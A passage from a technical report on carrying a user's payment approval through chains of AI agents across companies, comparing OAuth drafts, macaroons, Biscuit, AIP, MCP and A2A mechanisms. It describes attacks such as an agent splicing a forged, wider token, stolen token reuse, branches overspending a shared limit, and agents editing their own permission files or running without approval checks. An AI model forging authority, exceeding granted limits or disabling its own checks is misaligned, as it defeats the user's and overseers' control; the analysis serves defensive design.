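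McGuinness standardises how tokens represent C, but leaves the companies to agree on whether C may act for Dana. A companion IETF draft from July 2026 lets each actor sign its own step and the target it authorised. Unlike delegation_chain, it defines a request parameter for sending that proof to the server.

### Transaction Tokens inside one company

One request from an agent often sets off several internal calls. When B prepares the payment, its request might pass through the invoice archive, the accounting system and a fraud check, all run by Dana's company. If each service forwards B's original token, any of them could use it for something else.

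A Transaction Token replaces it for one job. When the request enters the company's systems, a central token service issues a short-lived signed token containing the user's identity, a transaction identifier and details that should stay fixed, such as invoice 118 and EUR 250. Internal services check this token and pass it along, so the accounting system can't change EUR 250 to EUR 390 without invalidating the signature.

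McGuinness gives the example of Alice, who lets an AI agent book a business trip. The booking company accepts an ordinary access token from outside, then creates a Transaction Token for the call to its internal booking tool. Alice remains the subject, and the booking tool becomes the actor that presents the token. Similarly, one Transaction Token could protect Dana's payment inside her company and another could protect it inside C's, but neither token is meant to be sent from one company to the other.

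### From B to C across company lines

C's company has its own authorisation server, which can't simply accept an access token meant for Dana's company. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to pass authorisation from one domain to another. With the additions Liu and colleagues propose for agents, the handoff goes as follows.

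1. B asks the server at Dana's company for a token exchange and names C's server as the destination.
2. Dana's server checks the handoff, asks her if necessary, and returns a grant. This is a signed token addressed to C's server, which cannot be used to pay anything directly.
3. B sends the grant to C over a secure channel.
4. C presents the grant to its own company's server.
5. C's server verifies the grant, applies its own policy and issues an access token that services in its own domain accept.

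The bank is a third organisation, so C's server has to issue another grant, this time for the bank's authorisation server. The companies use the same procedure at each boundary. Each server must trust the signing key of the one before it.

Identity chaining allows the servers to add, change or remove claims on the way, and it defines no format for the result. If Dana's server had put the EUR 250 limit in an ordinary claim, C's server could drop it without breaking the standard. Liu and colleagues restrict this freedom when the grant contains a delegation_chain:

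| Claim | What C's server may do | Consequence for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | Replace it with its own name | The next recipient has to trust C's server |
| sub (subject) | Map "dana" to a local name, such as "client-731" | The bank may need help to trace the payment to her |
| aud and exp (recipient and expiry) | Set new values | The new token can outlast her deadline |
| scope | Keep or narrow it, never widen it | C can't gain the right to pay invoice 119 |
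| delegated_policy | Carry it on; it should check for widening, but may rely on Dana's server | An error at Dana's server can pass through |
| delegation_chain | Carry it on | The bank can see the earlier handoffs |
| Evidence of consent | Leave it out for privacy reasons | The bank has to ask one of the servers whether she consented |

Liu and colleagues recommend token lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes but don't require the new token to expire when the old permission does. If the permission ends at 17:00 on Friday and C's server issues a 15-minute token at 16:55, the token remains valid until 17:10. The bank would accept an order at 17:05 if it checked only the token's expiry. To prevent this, either C's server has to cut the lifetime to five minutes or the bank has to check the deadline in the policy.

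The draft is also inconsistent about who signs the older records after the crossing. In one passage, the bank must verify each record with the key of the server that originally issued it. In another, the receiving server signs the earlier records again, so that its key alone verifies the whole chain. Under the latter rule, C's server replaces the signature of Dana's server, and the bank must rely on C's server for what happened at Dana's company. The only evidence from her side would then be A's and B's own signatures, which are optional.

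The actor-chain draft by Prasad and colleagues has a safer rule for restrictions that the receiving server doesn't recognise. It lets servers attach extra conditions to the intended target of a step. At a company boundary, the next server must either preserve and enforce an unfamiliar condition or refuse to issue a token. A server that couldn't enforce "pay only after delivery" would therefore block the payment instead of dropping the condition.

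A related draft, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), suits applications that already trust the same identity provider, the service where employees log in. After Dana logs in, the provider can issue a grant that another application's server accepts, so she doesn't have to log in or give consent there again. Liu and colleagues suggest ID-JAG as an optional way to confirm her identity when she first authorises A. It would also work between B and C if C's company accepted logins from Dana's identity provider, but proof that she logged in doesn't show that she approved invoice 118. In December 2025 Aaron Parecki, a co-author of the delegation_chain draft, proposed making it clearer where RFC 9396's structured details go in ID-JAG, so that the grant could name the invoice and the amount.

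For longer chains, *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that carries evidence of the delegation into the next exchange. The server can then issue an onward grant without making the user log in again. This proposal, too, is mainly intended for services that share an identity provider.

### Where the documents stand in December 2026

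An IETF draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. Anyone can submit one, so publication alone is no sign of support. The statuses differ widely:

| Document | Status | Expiry of the latest known version |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, RFC 8693, by Jones and colleagues | Proposed Standard since January 2020 | None |
| Identity chaining, by Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Approved; in the queue for publication as a Proposed Standard in August 2026 | 20 January 2027 |
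| Transaction Tokens | Working-group draft, not yet a standard in April 2026 | Not known |
| ID-JAG | Working-group draft, not yet a standard in June 2026 | Not known |
| delegation_chain, by Liu and colleagues | Individual draft, version 00 | 8 December 2026 |
| Actor-chain profiles, by Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft, version 01 | 17 December 2026 |
| Actor profile, by McGuinness | Individual draft, version 00 | 1 November 2026 |

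The actor-chain draft succeeds a version that Prasad and colleagues wrote in April for SPICE, another IETF working group, before they moved the work to OAuth. No newer version of delegation_chain or the actor profile is known, although the July draft on signed actor steps builds on the actor profile and expires on 5 January 2027.

A company can therefore build on token exchange now, and on identity chaining with little risk. The parts that would carry Dana's limits and prove each handoff are still proposals by a few authors. Two companies that want to use delegation_chain should agree in writing on version 00 and also settle the points it leaves open.

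### Relying on a central server

The main advantage of an authorisation server is that it can check current facts at each handoff. If Dana withdraws her permission at 10:03, the server can refuse B's request for C at 10:05, even though B still holds a valid token. It can also check whether someone has disabled agent B. If Dana's company has set it up to count the tokens issued for each invoice, it can refuse a second token for invoice 118.

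Companies can also use software they already know. The IETF's approval papers for identity chaining report many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) says that the underlying problems existed before AI agents, but that agents have made them more common and more urgent. Duende sells identity software, so it benefits from that urgency, but the many implementations suggest that companies need such a mechanism anyway.

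This makes every handoff depend on a server being available. Dana's payment needs five successful calls: one for A's handoff to B, two to get from B to C, and two to get from C to the bank. If each call works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed in 0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5% of cases, so about one payment in 200 would need another attempt. A retry hardly matters on Thursday morning, but an outage at 16:50 on Friday could make C miss the deadline. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids a call at each handoff by letting an agent sign a narrower token itself.

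Everyone downstream also has to trust the server. An attacker who controls the server at Dana's company can sign false records of her consent and issue tokens for payments she never saw. Signatures from A and B make their handoffs harder to forge, but only if the signed records include the limits and the bank requires those records. Dana's own signature on the payment would protect her decision if the bank checked it against a key that the server can't replace.

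## Passing the decision in a token that each agent can narrow

Some designs let whoever holds a token add restrictions and pass it on without contacting an authorisation server. The service at the end of the chain then checks the token and its restrictions. With such a token, A and B could hand over Dana's payment even during a server outage.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes such a token, designed as a safer alternative to web cookies and other bearer tokens. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The service that will eventually receive the request creates the macaroon, so in Dana's case the bank would issue one for her company's account.

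The signature comes from HMAC, a hash that also depends on a secret key. The bank hashes the identifier with a root key K that only it knows. After that, each new caveat is hashed with the previous result as the key. For two caveats c₁ and c₂:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

The finished macaroon contains the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁.

A toy version makes the effect visible. Add the key to a number that stands for the message, square the sum, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997:

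| Step | Calculation | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| The bank issues macaroon 7 with root key 321 | (321 + 7)² = 107,584 | 905 |
| Dana's company adds "at most EUR 400" | (905 + 400)² = 1,703,025 | 149 |
| A adds "only invoice 118" | (149 + 118)² = 71,289 | 502 |

B receives the two caveats and the signature 502. To remove "only invoice 118", B would need 149, which A did not pass on. If B changes the caveat to invoice 119, the bank starts again from 321, arrives at 40 instead of 502, and refuses. But B can add its own caveat, because that needs only 502 as the key. Someone could undo this toy calculation by taking square roots, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse HMAC.

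Every caveat has to hold, so nobody has to check whether a new one is narrower than the last. If B adds "at most EUR 500", the earlier EUR 400 limit still applies. Unfamiliar caveats are safe too, because the bank lists the conditions the payment meets and accepts the payment only if every caveat is on that list. If the bank's software has no code for "pay only after delivery", that caveat won't be on the list and the bank will refuse the payment.

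Macaroons can also express "ask Dana first", for which AP2 and Madhira's standard would need a custom constraint. Birgisson and colleagues call this a third-party caveat, because someone other than the bank has to confirm that the condition holds. For invoice 118 it would work like this:

1. Dana's company creates a fresh key and encrypts it twice. One copy, together with the condition "Dana has approved this payment", is for the company's approval service. The other is for the bank, locked with the macaroon's current signature, which the bank can recompute.
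2. The company adds both copies to the macaroon as a caveat.
3. C sends the approval service its copy, and the service asks Dana.
4. If she agrees, the service uses the fresh key to make a second macaroon, with caveats of its own: invoice 118, EUR 250, valid for ten minutes.
5. C ties the two macaroons together, so that no other service can reuse her approval, and sends them to the bank, which checks both.

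C can't remove the caveat, and the bank refuses the payment without the second macaroon. The bank needs no prior arrangement with the approval service, but it still has to mark her approval as used once it has paid.

The main drawback is that only the bank can check a macaroon. Checking requires the root key, and anyone with that key could also write a macaroon without the caveats, so the bank can't share it. C therefore can't tell whether B gave it a genuine macaroon until the bank accepts or rejects the payment. Birgisson and colleagues accepted this in return for speed. On their server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while signing with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458.

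### Biscuit tokens

Biscuit also lets holders add restrictions, but it uses public-key signatures instead of a shared secret. According to the documentation for Biscuit's Rust library, any application that has the issuer's public key can verify a token. C could therefore check the token B sent before starting work, and an auditor could check it too.

A Biscuit token is a chain of blocks. Suppose Dana's company issues one to A:

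1. The company creates a throwaway pair of keys, one secret and one public. It signs its block and the throwaway public key with its own root key, and puts the throwaway secret key at the end of the token.
2. To add a restriction, A creates another throwaway pair. It signs its new block and the new public key with the secret key it found in the token.
3. A removes that old secret key, puts the new one in its place, and sends the token to B.

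If B deletes A's block, the last remaining block contains a public key whose secret key B never received. The secret key at the end of the token no longer matches that public key, so the token fails verification. This protection depends on A destroying the old secret key, as intended in Biscuit's specification.

An agent can also seal the token. In Biscuit's Haskell library, a sealed token ends with a signature instead of a secret key, so nobody can add another block. C can still give a copy to someone else, who could use it unless the bank also checks who is presenting it.

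The restrictions are written in a version of Datalog, a small logic language. A's block for Dana's payment could contain two checks:

```
check if amount($a), $a <= 25000;
check if invoice($i), $i == 118;
```

The bank's software supplies the payment's actual amount and invoice number, and every check in every block must pass. If the software calls the amount "sum", the first check finds no "amount" and fails. A mismatch in names therefore blocks a valid payment but doesn't let a wrong one through.

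The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts Biscuit, lists implementations in Rust, Java, Haskell, Python and JavaScript. But Biscuit is only a token format, so two companies that adopt it still have to agree on names for amounts and invoices, on where to find each other's keys, and on how to send the token.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds some of those missing parts around Biscuit. The Agent Identity Protocol has two token formats. The compact format is a 356-byte signed JWT for a single hop, and the chained format is a Biscuit token for longer routes. An agent can't extend a compact token, so if A receives one and then wants to involve B, the issuer has to create a new chained token.

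Dana's chain would need three blocks:

| Block | Who adds it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 0, authority | Dana's company | Its identity, the permitted tools, a budget, the maximum number of delegations and an expiry time |
| 1, delegation | A | A and B as giver and receiver, the same or narrower rights and budget, and the purpose |
| 2, delegation | B | B and C as giver and receiver, the same or narrower rights and budget, and the purpose |

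After paying, C could add a completion block with the result and the cost. By default the block is C's own account, and C's signature proves who wrote it but not that it is true.

Prakash measured the size of test tokens in two programming languages. For three blocks, the sizes add up as follows:

| | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 444 | 388 | 340 | 1,172 bytes |
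| Rust | 520 | 420 | 376 | 1,316 bytes |

Each later delegation block also adds 340 to 380 bytes. Dana's chain would take up about a sixth of the usual 8 KB header limit, plus a little more for the invoice number and the supplier's account, which the test tokens didn't contain.

Checking a token is also fast. Verifying a compact token took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python, and a chain with five delegations took less than a millisecond in either language. In ten runs with a real language model, the protocol accounted for 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.75 seconds. Prakash ran everything on one machine, so the figures exclude network delays between companies, but the cryptography itself is not an obstacle. Creating a compact token in Rust took 18 microseconds on a modern laptop chip, so speed is also a weaker reason to accept the macaroon's shared secret.

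The security results need more caution. Prakash reports that AIP rejected all 600 attacks, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each: using a tool outside the permitted set, delegating too many times, presenting an expired token, checking a token against the wrong key, leaving the purpose blank, and altering a character in the token. Software that applies fixed rules should give the same answer every time, so the evidence is closer to six results than to 600. Prakash also designed the protocol, wrote the software and chose the attacks.

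An ordinary signed JWT stopped four of the six. It missed the excess delegation and the blank purpose, but those break rules that AIP introduced and a plain JWT doesn't have. The purpose rule requires only that the field isn't empty, so B could satisfy it by writing "task".

In a separate test, both versions of the software rejected 100 attempts to add tools, raise a budget or extend an expiry time. None of the tests covered a thief using a stolen token before it expires, agents working together to misuse their rights, or a series of payments that adds up to too much. Prakash acknowledges that the protocol doesn't prevent any of these.

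At the time of a call, the verifier checks only that the budget stated in the token isn't negative, and it doesn't keep a running total. In Dana's case, the bank itself would therefore have to compare the payment with the budget. The compact format calls the field "budget_usd", while the chained format counts in whole cents, and neither has a field for the currency. The protocol's ready-made checks cover tools, budget, number of delegations and time, so A would have to write its own check for invoice 118.

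It is also unclear how much the chain proves about who added each block. Prakash writes that every agent signs with its own key, but Biscuit normally signs a new block with the throwaway key in the token, and the paper doesn't explain how the agents' own keys are used with it. A signature from the throwaway key shows that some holder of the token added the block, but not that the holder was B.

### Proving each step from the tokens alone

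*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) uses the OAuth formats that many companies already use. It is an individual draft dated 27 August, addressed to WIMSE, the IETF working group on identity for software services, and expires on 28 February 2027. Asor's company, Attenu, has a software library based on the draft.

In this design each agent gets a separate JWT, and C presents all of them to the bank. Permissions use the structured details of RFC 9396, with an added "constraints" field for limits. C's token for invoice 118 could look like this, without some of the standard fields:

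```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
    "constraints": {
      "amount_cents": {"max": 25000},
      "invoice": {"one_of": ["118"]}
    }
  }],
  "cnf": {"jkt": "fingerprint-of-C's-key"},
  "del_depth": 2,
  "par_hash": "hash-of-B's-token",
  "exp": 1791447000
}
```

The "par_hash" field ties C's token to B's exact token. The "cnf" field names C's key, so a thief who copies the token can't present it without that key. The bank then goes through eight steps and refuses the payment at the first failure:

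1. Check the signature on every token. The first token must match a root key that the bank already trusts.
2. Hash each token and compare the result with "par_hash" in the next one.
3. Check that the positions run 0, 1, 2 and that the chain isn't too long.
4. Check that no token allows more than the one before it.
5. Check that no token has expired and that none outlasts the one before it.
6. Check that C holds the key named in the last token.
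7. Look for the tokens in a stored list of withdrawn ones.
8. Check the payment against the last token.

Step 4 proves that C has no more authority than B, and B no more than A. The draft allows only a few kinds of constraint, such as a maximum or a list of allowed values, so the bank can apply the subset test for typed fields to each pair of neighbouring tokens. If A's maximum is 40,000 cents and B's and C's are both 25,000, the bank checks that 25,000 ≤ 40,000 and then that 25,000 ≤ 25,000. As in Madhira's proposal, a token that leaves out an earlier limit fails. The bank needs the network only to refresh its list of withdrawn tokens.

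Step 1 of the draft fails to specify whose key must have signed the tokens after the first. C holds the whole chain, including A's token, so it could discard B's token and its own and make a new token that points directly to A's. In this new token, C could allow itself EUR 400 for any of the supplier's invoices. The hash would match, the authority would be no greater than A's, and C would hold the right key. If the bank accepted C's signature on the new token, all eight steps would succeed and the limit of EUR 250 for invoice 118 would no longer apply.

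The hash only stops C from attaching an existing token to a different parent, although Asor presents it as a defence against this sort of splicing. To prevent the splicing, the bank should require each token to be signed by the agent that held the previous one. A would then have to sign B's token and B would have to sign C's, so the bank would reject a token that C signed for itself.

Asor's draft and AIP also count depth differently. A maximum depth of 3 allows three delegations in AIP, but in Asor's draft it allows three tokens, and so only two handoffs. Dana's chain fits within both limits, but if C passed the work to a fourth agent, AIP would allow it and Asor's check would not.

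### InterSAGE and its registry

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also requires authority to stay the same or shrink, but an agent can't narrow its credential on its own. Each agent has an identity card that lists the most it may ever do. To create a helper, an agent requests a new card from its kernel, protected software that holds the agent's private key. The kernel checks that the helper's rights fall within the agent's own, and a central registry issues the card. Delegation therefore depends on a server again, but the registry can withdraw an agent's card together with the cards of all its helpers.

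Zou and colleagues criticise AIP for making every verifier run a Datalog engine. InterSAGE compares sets of permissions instead. An agent's developer declares the most permissions the agent can have, and the company that runs the agent chooses a subset. When two agents work together, they may use only the permissions that both agents' cards allow and the receiving agent's own policy accepts. An attacker who compromises the company's account still can't give the agent more permissions than its developer declared.

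In Dana's chain, B couldn't create C as a helper, because a helper must belong to its parent's organisation. Instead, B and C would verify each other's cards and work with the permissions they share. C could pay on B's behalf only if B's own card included "pay", even though B never contacts the bank. The permissions are also broad classes of action, such as reading files, so the bank couldn't learn about invoice 118 or EUR 250 from "pay" alone.

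Zou and colleagues describe their work as a positioning paper and leave formal proofs, speed measurements and attack tests for later. Their comparison table, which rates InterSAGE above AIP, therefore compares a design on paper with software that has been run.

### Two branches with EUR 400 each

Suppose Dana replaces her limit of EUR 400 per invoice with a total of EUR 400 for the week. A splits the work between B and another agent, D, and copies the total into both tokens. B's branch pays through one bank and D's through another.

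| Thursday | Order | Limit in the token | Result | Spent in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | B's branch pays EUR 400 | EUR 400 | Allowed | EUR 400 |
| 10:01 | D's branch pays EUR 400 | EUR 400 | Allowed | EUR 800 |

Both checks are correct, but neither bank can see the other's payment. With n branches, the possible total is n × EUR 400, or more if an agent can use the same token for several payments. Signatures can't solve this, because B's token doesn't change when D spends money.

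A could divide the money in advance, for example EUR 250 for B and EUR 150 for D. Then the branches can't exceed EUR 400 together, provided each bank adds up the payments made with its token. But the division can block payments that Dana's limit allows. If B's branch needs EUR 300 and D's needs EUR 50, the bank refuses B's payment even though the total is only EUR 350.

A shared counter avoids this. It starts at EUR 400, falls to EUR 100 after B's payment and to EUR 50 after D's. If both branches pay through the same bank, that bank can keep the counter. Both branches start from the same original token, so the bank can add up all spending under that token's identifier without calling Dana's company. If the branches use different banks, each bank has to consult a common counter before each payment, so the payment depends on a network connection again.

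Neither AIP nor the WIMSE draft provides such a counter. Prakash leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents, and Asor leaves the number of branches to whoever issues the tokens.

Copies are also hard to revoke, since an agent that can use a token without contacting anyone may not learn that Dana has withdrawn her permission. Both designs therefore rely mainly on short lifetimes. Prakash prefers less than an hour, and Asor recommends seconds to minutes for tokens that carry out an action. Dana's permission lasts until Friday, so A would need new tokens repeatedly. It makes more sense for her company to issue one each time she approves an invoice, which requires one call to a server at the start and none at the handoffs.

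### A valid chain for the wrong invoice

Narrowing can go wrong even when every agent follows the rules. Suppose A's token covers all of this supplier's invoices up to EUR 400. A asks B in plain text to pay invoice 118, but B misreads the request and gives C a token for "invoice 119, EUR 250". This narrowing is valid because invoice 119 comes from the same supplier and is below the limit. The signatures match, C does what its token allows, and the bank pays an invoice that Dana hasn't approved.

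None of these designs claims to prevent this. Prakash says the token can't control harmful actions within the granted scope. Zou and colleagues likewise exclude cases where planted text leads an agent to misuse permissions it really has. The token limits the damage a misunderstanding can do, but checking it can't show whether an action within those limits comes from a misunderstanding or serves the intended task.

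It therefore matters who restricts the token to invoice 118. If B does, the restriction reflects B's understanding of the job. If Dana's company puts the invoice number, amount and payee into the first token when she approves the payment, B can only pass on those terms or tighten them, and a token for invoice 119 would fail. A third-party caveat that requires her approval would have the same effect, because C couldn't show the bank an approval for invoice 119.

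## Getting the record through MCP, A2A and the frameworks' own approval systems

A token that names invoice 118 protects Dana only if it reaches the software that needs it. A, B and C exchange MCP and A2A messages, and each agent's framework has its own approval feature. Neither protocol has a standard field for a record like A-118, Dana's approval of the invoice, and the frameworks mostly store approvals in a form that other frameworks can't read.

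### How an MCP tool server asks for authority

MCP uses dates as version numbers. The version current in September 2026, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, was 2026-07-28. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a tool server tells the caller which scopes it needs. Suppose B wants to release invoice 118 for payment in the invoice system of Dana's company:

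1. B's software calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses with the HTTP status 401, and its reply should name the required scope, for example "invoices:release".
2. B's software reads a public document about the tool server, which names the authorisation server to use.
3. It asks that authorisation server for a token and has to include the tool server's address in the request. Dana consents in a browser.
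4. It repeats the call with the token, and sends the token again with every later request.

If B has a token but its scopes are too narrow, the server should answer with status 403 and list all the scopes the operation needs. B's software then requests the new scopes along with those it requested before. This keeps the permissions that other operations need, but the token gains scopes with each challenge, whereas authority should only shrink along a chain. If B started with "invoices:read", it ends up with a token that can read and release invoices. Before handing on a task, B should get a narrower token for that task.

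The challenge lists only scopes, so it has no place for Dana's conditions. A server that requires proof of her approval can request it only in an optional description meant for people to read.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, and these rules apply only to connections over HTTP. A tool server that runs as a local program and connects through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment. If C's bank tool works that way, with C's login stored on the machine, no scope challenge comes before a payment. Microsoft also notes that MCP has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before it runs, so someone has to add the code that compares a payment with Dana's limits.

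### Why a tool server may not forward a token

An MCP tool server must check that the authorisation server issued the token specifically for it. It must not accept or pass on any other token, and the client must not send it a token issued elsewhere.

Without this rule, any tool server that B calls could use B's token at other services. Suppose B uses the invoice system and a currency converter, and both accept the same token. A malicious converter could copy the token from B's request and release invoices with it. If each token works at only one server, the invoice system will reject the token B sent to the converter.

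Under this rule, every connection in a chain needs its own token. If the invoice system has to call the bank, it can't forward the token B sent. It needs a new one for the bank, perhaps obtained through the token exchange in RFC 8693. The issuer has to include Dana's EUR 250 limit in the new token, because the limit doesn't carry over automatically.

The rule also restricts tokens that agents can narrow themselves. A macaroon that the bank accepts as authority to pay is a token for the bank, so on a strict reading, an MCP server in the middle isn't allowed to pass it on. The rule doesn't cover Dana's signed approval as long as nobody can use it to log in. B can send A-118 as evidence, but C still needs its own token to enter the bank's system.

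An MCP message could carry A-118 as a handle. Now that MCP has dropped sessions, a server that needs to remember something can return a handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls. An advantage, according to WorkOS, is that a model can reason about handles and pass them to another step. For an approval, relying on the model is also a weakness, because it could write "A-117" instead of "A-118" or leave the handle out. A handle is safe only if the server looks up the record, compares it with the payment and refuses the payment if they differ.

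MCP messages also have a metadata field, "_meta", which ordinary software can fill in without the model. *Agent Passport System (APS)* (2026), an individual IETF draft, defines how to bind delegated authority to an MCP tool call. The client and server would both have to support the draft, because a server can't be expected to enforce a metadata entry it doesn't recognise.

### Agent cards and the waiting state in A2A

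Before B sends C a task, it reads C's agent card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the card has been at /.well-known/agent-card.json since version 0.3, released in July 2025. In version 1.0, the card includes an ordered list of the ways to call C. It also lists login methods, such as an API key in a header, and supported extensions, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the version 1 data types.

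The card describes how B can log in to C, but not how to get the credentials. In the May 2025 version, Google left that step outside the protocol, so the client obtained a key or token in whatever way the identity provider required and sent it in an HTTP header. This login authenticates B to C, but doesn't show that Dana approved a payment.

C may discover during a task that it needs more authority. If B sends invoices 118 and 119 together and C finds no approval for 119, C can put the task in the state TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED and wait. The protocol doesn't define what the permission covers once it is granted, as AGNTCY noted, and developers have decided this for themselves in different ways.

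a2a_rust's *auth.rs*, part of a community library, has its own fields for the request: an address where the user can authorise it, the login method, a list of scopes and an explanation for people. MuleSoft makes a gateway policy for the older version 0.3.0. It looks for the resulting token inside the message, at "message.parts[].data.auth_credentials.accessToken". If B's software puts the token in a header, that policy won't find it.

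MuleSoft also risks exposing the secret token by putting it in the parts of an A2A message, which hold the text, files and data that the receiving agent works on. If a framework gives all the parts to its model, the model could repeat the token in a summary. MuleSoft's policy also returns its challenge with HTTP status 200, which normally means success, so an operator who searches the logs for 401 and 403 errors would miss a payment that is waiting for authorisation.

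DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* proposes using verifiable credentials for the waiting step. These are signed statements that a holder can show to anyone who trusts the issuer. If Dana's company issued one for invoice 119, C could check it without an account there. The two companies would still have to agree on the credential's fields.

### Extensions and the Secure Passport

A2A leaves such additions to extensions. C lists the extensions it supports in its agent card, each identified by a web address. B requests an extension when it sends a task and puts the extra data in the message's metadata, separate from the text.

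The A2A project's example extension, Secure Passport, carries context about the caller. It contains the caller's identifier and a free-form object called "state", and it can also contain a session number and the caller's signature over the state. The project designed it for information such as a preferred currency or a customer's loyalty level, so that the receiving agent doesn't need to ask. B could use it for Dana's records:

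```json
{
  "parts": [{"text": "Please pay invoice 118."}],
  "metadata": {
    "address-of-secure-passport": {
      "clientId": "agent-B",
      "state": {
        "permission": "the complete signed record P-7",
        "approval": "the complete signed record A-118"
      },
      "signature": "signature-of-agent-B"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer signature is B's, so it proves only that B sent this state. Dana's own signature has to stay inside the records, or a compromised B could write and sign any approval. The state is also free-form, so C needs separate definitions for "uses" and "valid_until".

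A2A allows an agent to ignore a requested extension that it doesn't support. C could therefore read "Please pay invoice 118" and act on it without looking at the metadata. B should check C's card first, and it can hold back the payment order until a reply from C confirms that the extension is active. It would be better to define a dedicated approval extension, mark it as required in C's card, and have C reject any payment task without a record.

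Even then, B learns only that C's software recognises the extension. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents keep their inner workings private, so B can't see whether C passes the record to its bank tool or drops it after reading the message.

### What the frameworks do with a "yes"

Inside a framework, an approval is usually a response to a prompt from one running program. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval features by what the user approves, how fine-grained the approval is, what triggers the prompt, which responses are possible, how the product limits fatigue and what information the user sees. The products differ widely. The code editor Cursor gives administrators four settings (allow, warn, require an extra check, deny), while Microsoft Agent Framework can make an agent prompt the user when its confidence falls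 below a threshold.

The table covers five frameworks. A restart matters because Dana may answer hours after the question, when the program that asked it has stopped.

| Framework | What the person approves | Where the answer is | After a restart | In another framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | One tool call, or later calls to the same tool as well | The saved state of the run | Available if the developer saved that state | Not usable; the state has the SDK's own format |
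| LangGraph | Whatever the developer's code puts in the question | A checkpoint of the program's state | Available from a database, lost from memory | Not usable; code has to copy it into a message |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.0 | One call to a tool marked for approval | The conversation, or a workflow checkpoint | Available if the developer saved either one | Not usable without translation |
| Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) | One tool call, sometimes with extra data in the answer | The events of the session | Depends on the session store; ADK 1.14.0, which introduced the feature, excluded database storage | Not usable without translation |
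| Claude Code and Claude Agent SDK | One tool call, or a rule for later calls | The running session, or a settings file for a rule | The rule remains; a single answer normally doesn't | Not usable; the rules use Claude's tool names |

The last column matches Kodathala and colleagues' audit of ten products. If A sends a remote agent only a plain-text task, that agent doesn't get Dana's approval from any of these stores.

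Handoffs within one framework are easier, but approval rules still don't carry over automatically. *AgentFlow* (2026), which presents a method for analysing agent programs from their source code, gives an example in the style of OpenAI's SDK. The developer sets an email tool to require approval every time and separately defines a handoff from a research agent to an operations agent. The approval rule belongs to the tool, so it would not cover a second email tool that the operations agent had without that setting. *AgentFlow* adds that ordinary analysis of program dependencies can miss such connections because each framework defines them in its own way.

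In OpenAI's SDK and in LangGraph, a nested agent can pass a question up to the outer program for a person to answer. Claude Code's subagents use the main session's permissions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes five permission levels in Claude Code, from asking before every dangerous action to "bypassPermissions", which has no approval checks. If the main session uses "bypassPermissions", so do its subagents.

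Translating a level by its name is also unreliable. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* describes Claude Code's default as asking about dangerous actions, while *Reframing LLM Agent Security* describes it as asking about every action. An adapter that maps "default" to another product's "default" could therefore produce different rules depending on which description it was based on.

An agent that can write files may also be able to edit the file that holds its own permission rules. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform that runs coding agents for scientists, therefore lets agents edit the user's project files freely but requires approval for any other write in the home directory. Dana's record needs the same protection, because a signature does not help if A can change the setting that makes its framework check signatures.

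A stored answer must also stay tied to the request it answers. In CopilotKit's *Governed Action Approval UI*, a sample program pauses before sending an email and continues only if the reply contains a "yes", the same action number and the same policy reference. This stops an approval for one email from releasing another, provided the recipient and text don't change during the pause. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) guards against such changes by saving the whole call, including its parameters, and resuming from the saved copy. The agent gets a number for the pending approval and a notice when the person has decided, so it can do other work in the meantime.

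### Decision record 0030 and approvals for one action

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit offers one place for such checks across several frameworks. It attaches to connection points each framework already has, such as LangChain's callbacks, ADK's plugins and Microsoft Agent Framework's middleware, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026). Its policy engine intercepts every action before it runs. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, May 2026) presented the toolkit as a companion to Agent Framework 1.0.

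The toolkit's developers keep numbered records of their design decisions. Record 0030, from September 2026, is titled "Action-Bound Approval Protocol". Action binding, which Kodathala's team called effect binding, means that an approval covers one exact call.

Earlier entries in Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* include accepted rules for the toolkit that block an action when policy evaluation fails (0013), keep a parent's prohibitions in force when policies merge (0014) and pass a ceiling on trust to delegated agents (0016). Two records on sharing identity keys and policies between organisations (0007 and 0008) were still proposals in the June 2026 list. The toolkit therefore suits A's handoff to B better than B's handoff to another company.

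UT Austin teaches a stricter version of action binding in its course slides. The approval covers the content, the targets, the identity, the time and the preconditions, and it lapses if any of them changes. The software must recheck them immediately before acting. If the supplier cancels invoice 118 after Dana approves it, the approval lapses because a precondition has failed, even though the amount and the payee still match.

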